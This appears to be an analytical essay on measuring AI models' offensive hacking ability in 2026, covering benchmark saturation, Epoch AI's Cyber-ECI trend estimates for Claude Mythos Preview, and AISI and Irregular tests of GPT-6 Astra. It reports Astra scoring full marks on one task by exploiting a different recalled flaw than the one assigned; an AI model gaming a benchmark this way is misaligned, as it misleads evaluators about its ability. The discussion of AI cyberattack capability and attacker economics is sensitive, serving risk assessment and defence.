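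The comparisons aren't perfectly even, because Anthropic ran the ExploitGym tests of its own models and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Still, saturation explains much of the difference between the first row and the others. The same thing happened when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberMaterial reported that the model's score rose from 81.8% to 85.6% on CyberGym, but from 25.95% to 39.5% on ExploitGym.

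### Astra's perfect score

A model reached the maximum score on ExploitBench less than four months after the benchmark's release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if the model ran its own code in any of them, so a score of 100% does not mean that every attempt succeeded.

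Taken at face value, a perfect score shows that Astra had passed every level ExploitBench can measure, but not by how much. If the trend line had predicted 95% for that month, Astra could have scored at most 5 points above it, however capable it was, so the months-ahead calculation would understate any large jump. A saturated test can therefore support restricting a model under the level view while making the same model look unremarkable under the jump view.

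OpenAI thought that contamination might have inflated the score. A benchmark is contaminated if a model has already seen its tasks or their solutions in training, and the 41 flaws were public, as were write-ups of some exploits. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different known flaw that it recalled and received full marks. ExploitBench's random checks stop a model from reusing old addresses, but not from using another flaw it recalls. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject this kind of success.

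Contamination doesn't always distort scores. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues compared how often four models reproduced flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. None did significantly better on the older flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. But that was in 2025, with much weaker models, so the results are little evidence about Astra.

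OpenAI responded by building a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%.

Contamination may explain a large part of the fall from 100% to 39% or only a small one, because OpenAI changed other things too. The new set tests whether the model can run its own code, apparently without credit for earlier steps. It includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone, and OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. The scoring of repeated attempts probably differs as well. Since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the figure is presumably an average over several attempts, which is stricter than taking the best of five.

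The lower score is better evidence of Astra's level because the model can't have learned these flaws in training. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days, whereas ExploitBench supplies known flaws. In a separate internal test, Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in that test were zero-days.

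The gap between the two models is also larger on the new set. Astra scored about 3.4 times as high as Sol on it, compared with about 1.3 times on the original ExploitBench, which is saturated. The 3.4 figure uses the 11.5% that Sol scored when it ran into fewer limits. The headline figures suggest seven times because they use Sol's 5.5%, which OpenAI explains in a footnote was an artefact of the 300-turn limit.

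ExploitGym can still measure some further improvement. Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3% on a revised version with 869 tasks and no time limit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898. If 65% of the revised tasks are achievable, Astra has solved about two-thirds of them.

Rebuilding a benchmark makes its scores informative about level again, but it interrupts the trend. Scores on OpenAI's set of 20 flaws have been published for only two models, too few for a trend line. The older tests with long records are becoming less informative, and OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used to assess High capability because models had saturated them. To track hacking ability over a longer period, researchers have to connect results from tests that were informative at different times, as Epoch AI did with its combined index.

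## Was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview was probably well ahead of the trend in exploit development when Anthropic announced it. It is hard to tell whether it was ahead in vulnerability discovery, because companies began spending much more on finding vulnerabilities at the same time. Epoch AI reached both conclusions in June 2026 after reviewing the public evidence. Its estimate of a seven-month lead depends on how it combined the benchmarks and which earlier models it compared Mythos Preview with. Models released since June also change the answer.

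### How the Cyber-ECI works

The Cyber-ECI is a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale. As Epoch AI explains, a model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks. Researchers work out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models that took several of them. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

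The method comes from the statistics of exams, where it goes by the name of item response theory. For each benchmark, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known results.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%. Near the top, the same gain raises the score only from 95% to 98%, and a few faulty tasks could easily create or hide a difference that small. Saturated benchmarks are therefore of little use for measuring the strongest models, and their estimated capability depends mostly on results from harder tests.

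Epoch AI set the units of the general scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The scale has no maximum.

Epoch AI normally makes an index for one subject by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculating each model's capability from that subject's tests alone. The Cyber-ECI also includes hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The June version used about fifteen, including capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained hacking exercises with a hidden string to retrieve), simulated company networks and the exploit benchmarks described earlier. Only one explicitly tested defence, by asking models to write rules that detect attacks. The index mainly measures exploit development, so a lead on it is weak evidence of the ability to find flaws.

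Epoch AI gathered the scores from leaderboards, companies' system cards and points on published graphs. Most tests counted a model's average success on a single attempt, but the test on OpenAI's simulated networks allowed sixteen attempts. The index reduces the effect of this difference by comparing models with one another on each test and giving each test its own difficulty. Epoch AI also couldn't confirm the details of one security company's private web-hacking benchmark, which is a more serious weakness.

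### A lead of about seven months

Epoch AI found that scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025, and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead.

Much of Mythos Preview's gain came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and a benchmark of cryptocurrency contracts. Anthropic created the contract benchmark and ran its own models on ExploitGym, so the estimate is not fully independent of Anthropic. But Epoch AI also left out two results that favoured Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete AISI's second simulated network, but AISI hadn't published the average number of steps, which the index needed. Epoch AI left out Anthropic's newest results on real-world exploits because they came too late to include and the maximum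 achievable score was unknown.

The 90% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's lead is 3 to 13 months, and for GPT-5.5's lead it is 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the two leads could be equal, but that would require Mythos Preview's true lead to be near the bottom of its range and GPT-5.5's to be near the top.

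We can estimate how likely that is. Mythos Preview's central estimate is 4 months above the bottom of its interval, and GPT-5.5's is 2 months below the top of its own. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the margin of error on the difference between the leads is

√(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 months.

The estimated difference is 4 months, slightly less than the margin. On these assumptions, the chance that Mythos Preview was really further ahead is a little over 90%. The true chance is probably higher, because Epoch AI measured both leads from the same line, and an error in the line's height would shift both together.

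The size of the lead is much less certain. If a developer had set J, the lead that counts as a sharp break, at 6 months, the estimate of 7 months would have met the jump test, but the interval includes both 3 and 12 months. The interval also depends on the assumption that a straight line from early 2025 is the right comparison.

### Why early tests showed parity with GPT-5.5

Some people who said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were comparing it with a weaker version of Mythos Preview. Testers had worked with two checkpoints, or snapshots of the model from different points in its development. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5 on the Cyber-ECI, but the one Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April was much stronger.

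AISI's results for Mythos Preview depended on which checkpoint it tested. Zvi reported in April that the early checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10, but the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 6. Anyone who had only the early checkpoint's result could reasonably have called the two models equal.

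AISI took this as a warning that an important gain in ability doesn't always come with a new model release. The warning also applies to thresholds, because a developer could test an early checkpoint, find it below the danger level and then release a later one above it.

Benchmark saturation made the confusion worse. Even the April checkpoint scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, and stronger models could also solve nearly all of the older capture-the-flag exercises. Before the harder benchmarks came out in May, a sceptic could have misjudged the model despite reading the available scores correctly.

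### Did the model find more flaws, or did people search harder?

Benchmarks don't show whether Mythos Preview was also a jump in vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic benchmark, but it also measures exploitation. Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time on that test, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

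Epoch AI examined public records of flaws at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The number of flaws rated High or Critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the counts to rise further because flaws take time to reach the public record.

These counts depend on how much searching people did as well as on the model's skill. If a model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of searching, tripling the budget will triple the number it finds without any improvement in the model. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. Since the partners weren't necessarily paying for the credits, Epoch AI couldn't say what the searches cost. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and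 budget.

The partners, which had received free credits from Anthropic, gave favourable accounts of the model. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. That claim included OpenAI's models, so it suggests that frontier models in general were good at this work, but does not show that Mythos Preview stood out.

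The strongest evidence against a jump comes from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. It is one of the most heavily audited codebases, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

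Epoch AI concluded that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That is plausible, but if the earlier audits had left few flaws, even a far better model would have found few. The curl result shows that older tools could do very well on code that people had already searched repeatedly, but it doesn't show how the models compare on neglected code.

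AISLE's experiment with small open models also suggests that the ability to find vulnerabilities was not new, although the models had been shown where to look. Epoch AI still thought the result could matter a great deal, because with a cheap model many defenders can afford to search different parts of a codebase at once.

Mythos Preview probably did improve on earlier models in checking and ranking the flaws it found. A model that can write an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported few false alarms. It also found that the model could chain several low-severity flaws into a serious attack, and this helped its staff decide which minor flaws to fix first. People are slow to check flaws by hand, so better checking and ranking by the model could have a large practical effect even if it was hardly better at spotting flaws.

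### One model, two trend lines

Earlier in the year, people had also argued about whether Mythos Preview broke the trend in overall AI capability. In the model's system card, Anthropic published a version of the general index based mostly on its own internal benchmarks. Using only the Claude models that had set a new record, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. Anthropic found ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models it chose as the meeting point of the lines.

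The choice matters so much because the second line covers very few models. Suppose an index had been rising by 1 point a month, and then a new model added 8 points in 2 months. If the second line starts just before the jump, its slope is 4 points a month, and the rate of progress appears to have quadrupled. If it starts four months earlier, the same data show a rise of 12 points in 6 months, and the rate appears only to have doubled.

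Anthropic acknowledged that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had wide error bars. The company said its greatest uncertainty was the selection of benchmarks and that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos Preview was close to the trend across all laboratories. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cited Naam's graph as evidence that the model was "not actually far off trend" on a broad measure of ability.

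In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd at first treated the two results as a disagreement between indices. Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's. A commenter pointed out that Naam had started from Anthropic's data. The two graphs therefore differed mostly in which other models they included.

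Ryan Greenblatt's doubts about this conversion are reasonable. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with the public ones, because few models and tests linked the two sets. Todd also reported that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the converted score of about 161 slightly too high. Correcting this would put Mythos Preview even closer to the all-developer trend, so the error does not support the view that the model was a jump.

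Zvi thought that Naam's comparison was probably meaningful but that Mythos Preview should instead be compared with earlier Claude models. It presumably shared the weaknesses that had kept those models behind OpenAI's. If it had caught up anyway, forecasters should expect more from later Claude models. This argument works well for predicting Anthropic's next release, but defenders who want to know when attackers could get a dangerous tool should care more about the best model from any company.

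In any case, neither graph measured hacking specifically, so Naam's result doesn't contradict the lead that Epoch AI later found on the Cyber-ECI.

### Do points on an index mean anything?

Calling a model's improvement a big leap requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of ability, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. No such scale exists for AI, which is a deeper objection to all these graphs. The ECI's spacing comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and another curve might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

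Measuring leads in months avoids part of this problem. Doubling every score would double both the gap and the slope, so the lead would stay the same, and adding 50 points to every score would change neither. But stretching or squeezing only part of the scale can change the lead. Imagine four models, released six months apart, that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Six months later a fifth scores 6, when the line predicted 5, so it is six months ahead. A scale that squeezed the top could keep the models in the same order but give the fifth a score of 5, which would put it exactly on trend.

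New benchmarks can cause a similar distortion. Researchers design tests to separate the best current models, so a new test can reveal differences between them that older tests did not show. The estimate of Mythos Preview's lead depends heavily on how the index connects two such tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, to older, easier ones.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Zvi quotes, gave an example of how a measure can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. If a test measures the share of tasks requiring an IQ of 120 that the AI can do, its score will go from 0% to 100% in year 20. Alexander thought that progress in hacking had been mostly continuous, since scores on the benchmark Cybench had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Zvi replied that sometimes the tasks that matter are the ones that require a certain level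 of ability, and then smooth progress really does have a sudden effect.

The objection counts against confident claims that Mythos Preview was on trend as much as claims that it was a leap, because both require an evenly spaced scale. The level test only requires that a higher score reliably means a better hacker. If that holds and a model with a score of L is dangerous, then every model that scores above L is dangerous too, even if the points are unevenly spaced.

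### How fast is the trend itself?

AISI uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a human expert would need for a task. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For example, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on hacking tasks at 16 minutes. Experts timed over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. The revision also affects what counts as a jump. A model that followed the faster trend for six months would make as much progress as the slower trend predicts in about ten, so it would be about four months ahead of the November trend but on the February one.

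Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because the two models had almost exhausted its tests. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least 8 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, so the tests could not show at what task length either model would begin to fail.

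The February estimate was fairly stable. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. AISI also compared the estimate with results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. These implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Because adding one exceptional model changed the slope so little, a single release can't establish a new trend.

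A separate estimate from before Mythos Preview is slightly slower. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

The Lyptus study also shows why testers have to hold computing budgets constant. A model reads and writes text in small chunks called tokens, and a token limit restricts how long it can work. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than Mythos Preview's estimated lead on the Cyber-ECI. AISI held its limit at 2.5 million tokens for this reason, although it acknowledged that this understated what the models could do.

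### Adding the models released since June

If Mythos Preview was a one-off, later models should have fallen back towards the earlier trend. This was plausible because the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. A company can make such an increase in size once, bringing forward some future progress, but can't easily repeat it every few months.

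Later scores don't show a return to the earlier trend. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had both scored 171 on the Cyber-ECI, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

These scores allow a rough check against the June trend. Mythos Preview scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5 and was about 4 months further ahead of the trend. Since both models came out in April, the old trend must have been rising by about 3/4 of a point per month. Extending it at that rate gives the following results.

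| Model | Month in 2026 | Cyber-ECI score | Old trend, estimated | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 | 160 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 165 | 160 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 171 | 163.5 | 10 |

The ten months for Astra are approximate, because the slope comes from rounded figures and Epoch AI may have adjusted the scale between June and October. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. But the best score rose by 6 points in the five months after Mythos Preview, or 1.2 points per month. Unless the old trend was rising at least that fast, Astra was further ahead of it than Mythos Preview had been.

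Including the later models in the trend makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, so a straight line from there to Astra rises 14 points in six months, or about 2.3 a month. That line passes through 159.3 in April. Mythos Preview is then

(165 − 159.3) / 2.3 ≈ 2.5 months ahead.

This is an extreme case because it ignores the slower progress of 2025. A line fitted to all the models since early 2025 would probably give a lead of between 2.5 and 7 months. Mythos Preview still looks like a jump, but a smaller one, and more like the start of faster progress than a one-off.

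Other evidence since June suggests that progress has stayed fast. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", after both models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put above the trend from before Astra. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether hacking ability jumped once and then returned to its old rate of improvement, or began to improve faster permanently.

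Measured against the trend available in April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. Its lead shrinks when the trend includes later models, because those models were so strong. Under the jump view, rapid progress after a release can therefore make the original decision to restrict a model look less justified, even though the model's ability has not changed.

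## What have independent evaluators found?

Some of the scores behind Epoch AI's index came from developers testing their own models. Two outside organisations, the UK government's AISI and the security company Irregular, have published detailed tests of the models in this dispute. Both rely on developers for access to models, so neither is completely independent, but they choose the tasks and judge the results themselves.

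### Mythos Preview in April

AISI tests models' hacking ability mainly with capture-the-flag tasks, which test particular skills in isolation, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks of that difficulty before April 2025. Two years before the Mythos test, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

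The range, which AISI calls The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An average gain of six steps was therefore enough to produce the first complete attacks.

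Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The failure was poor evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems.

Both results depended on how much computation AISI allowed, which was 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven earlier models on the two ranges and found that performance rose "log-linearly" with computation, without levelling off. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. An attacker who spent more on computation than AISI did could probably have got further with the same model.

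### GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint

The stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the early checkpoint or GPT-5.5. AISI reports that it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes in twenty attempts fell at random, the newer one would still have had six or more about 18% of the time. The same calculation applies to the newer checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5. But the newer checkpoint also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the difference between them.

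Two of AISI's other figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 100%, shouldn't be read as a rise. In April, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks with up to 50 million tokens. In the later report, it succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks with only 2.5 million. AISI grouped the tasks by difficulty in April and by the time experts need in the later report. A long task isn't necessarily hard for a model, and AISI notes that models easily complete some tasks that people find difficult. AISI had also received the newer checkpoint by the time of the later report.

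AISI judged GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It thought hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, rather than the result of training models to hack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that several companies' models may therefore be improving at roughly the same time. If so, Mythos Preview seems less likely to be a fluke, and a developer can't stay below a cyber threshold just by leaving hacking out of its training.

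The Last Ones soon became too easy as well. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation in later tests. When weaker models failed, AISI couldn't tell whether they lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for a threshold because a model that only has trouble with planning could still be dangerous when a skilled person supplies the plan, even though it wouldn't meet a condition that requires it to work alone.

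### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a goal but doesn't plant a flaw or a route to that goal, so the model may have to discover a zero-day, which OpenAI's first condition for a Critical rating also involves. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%).

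CyScenarioBench tests long attacks in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. The third set, Atomic Challenges, has 22 narrower tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
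| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber's difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they did not match the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So it would be a mistake to set a danger level at, say, half of the Hard challenges and assume that a model below it couldn't do anything worse. The Elite label has held up so far, since neither model solved any Elite challenges.

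On CyScenarioBench, Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. For an attacker who can keep trying, that may matter more than the average success rate of 59%.

The evasion result is perhaps the most useful one for defenders. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into systems but hardly any better at avoiding detection. Sol had already scored close to the maximum on the other Atomic tasks, so Astra had little room to improve on its scores, but there was plenty of room on evasion.

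Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker run commands on any vulnerable server they could reach over the network, and the exploit worked on the latest release. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attack would need a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

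Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to create a "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that Astra had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". A critic of OpenAI's Critical rating could reasonably cite this, since both of OpenAI's conditions for the rating require success against hardened systems or targets. OpenAI had initially said only that its preliminary tests could not rule out a Critical rating. But "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened", and OpenAI had also run its own tests.

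### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a route for the model to find. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a network with no planted route.

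*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
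|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that figure, but the run's time and cost were roughly a third of what is typical for the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. That comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

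GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, so we can be fairly confident that its true success rate there is at least 78%. A model with a true rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. In April, Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on a much easier range.

AISI was also struck by the Astra models' methods, which it had not seen models use on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This claim of novelty is more convincing than most because there was no planted route, so the models could not succeed just by spotting a designer's puzzle.

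Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded every time. Irregular's tests of the same two models show smaller gains. A count of complete solutions leaves out near misses, and AISI also noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

For the same reason, nobody can work out from the Zero Energy results how many months ahead of trend Astra was. AISI said the range was significantly harder than The Last Ones but couldn't say by how much. AISI also hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

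### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its public models from helping with attacks. This makes sense for judging a cyber capability threshold, since the developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs. But the results don't show what the public could do with the released version.

AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI said they effectively started from "assumed compromise", like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The results are therefore much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can break in from outside. The mistake matters less for comparisons with The Last Ones, because AISI designed its earlier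 ranges to start inside the network too. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The Zero Energy range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. According to Thesis9, AISI said the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This removed some ways in, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, but also left the models with less to search through.

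Despite these limits, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the second of its two conditions: carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. There is strong evidence that the attacks were novel, because AISI had not planted a route, and that the models worked without human help. The evidence is weaker for "from start to finish", because the models started with a foothold, and for "hardened", because nobody was defending the network. Someone who thinks a hardened company network must have people watching it could accept all of AISI's results and still think they don't show a Critical capability.

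### "Step up" and "step change"

Evaluators often make a claim about level and a claim about trend in the same sentence. AISI said in April that Mythos Preview was "a step up" at a time when hacking performance was already improving rapidly. Anthropic's supporters and critics could each quote a different half of that sentence. AISI also reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks.

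AISI later said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. In a separate post on open-weight models, it called the two "recent jumps". Thesis9 reports that by December AISI had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". This is evidence that progress was faster than well-informed people had predicted, but it doesn't measure how much faster.

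The NCSC responded on the same day as AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title suggests a sudden break, but the summary line refers to "unrelenting progress", which sounds more like a steep trend. Both descriptions can be true, because smooth progress can have sudden effects.

The NCSC was more careful about the absolute level of capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's warning that the results are not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards.

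| Statement | Claim about level | Claim about trend |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview | Can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside | A "step up" amid rapid progress |
| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Could endanger real systems, but did not defeat fully hardened targets | A "sharp increase" over GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AISI on Zero Energy | Supports OpenAI's Critical rating | A "rapid advance" since April |
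| NCSC on Zero Energy | Could perhaps compromise some UK company networks | A "major step change" |

The tests support the claims about level more directly than the claims about trend. AISI and Irregular recorded how models performed when attacking particular targets. A claim about trend needs a series of comparable results, and of these tests, only AISI's capture-the-flag tasks have provided a long one. Irregular based its "sharp increase" on two OpenAI models, which isn't enough to show that Astra was ahead of a trend.

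The NCSC's advice also depends mostly on level. It told organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, to install fixes on the rest within hours rather than days, and to replace old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. An organisation that a model can break into today should do these things whether the model's ability arrived suddenly or gradually. The NCSC also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That warning depends on how fast models have improved, but not on a break from trend, because a steep, smooth rise would make an old analysis out of date just as quickly.

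### From a simulated network to a real one

A completed range shows that a model can carry out every step of an attack in the right order without help, which answers the objection that models can only do isolated exercises. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than the range required.

A real network may have defenders who notice the attack, and the risk of being noticed adds up over a long operation. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps, and that each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops it. If the chances are independent, the probability that the attacker gets through all the steps is

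0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

A model that always succeeds on the undefended range would succeed 19% of the time on this network, or 52% of the time if defenders caught only 2% of steps. Small improvements in detection can therefore greatly reduce a model's chance of success, and a range without defenders can't measure that effect.

Even a 19% success rate could be serious if the attacker doesn't care which company they break into. At $168 per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, an attacker could try 100 similar networks for $16,800 and expect to get into about 19 of them. The same success rate would be much less useful to a spy who needs to get into one particular company.

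Defenders may still be able to notice these attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra was barely better than Sol at evasion in Irregular's tests, and the NCSC thought that attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable. But defenders would also have to respond in time, and Astra's fastest run would easily have fitted between one working day and the next.

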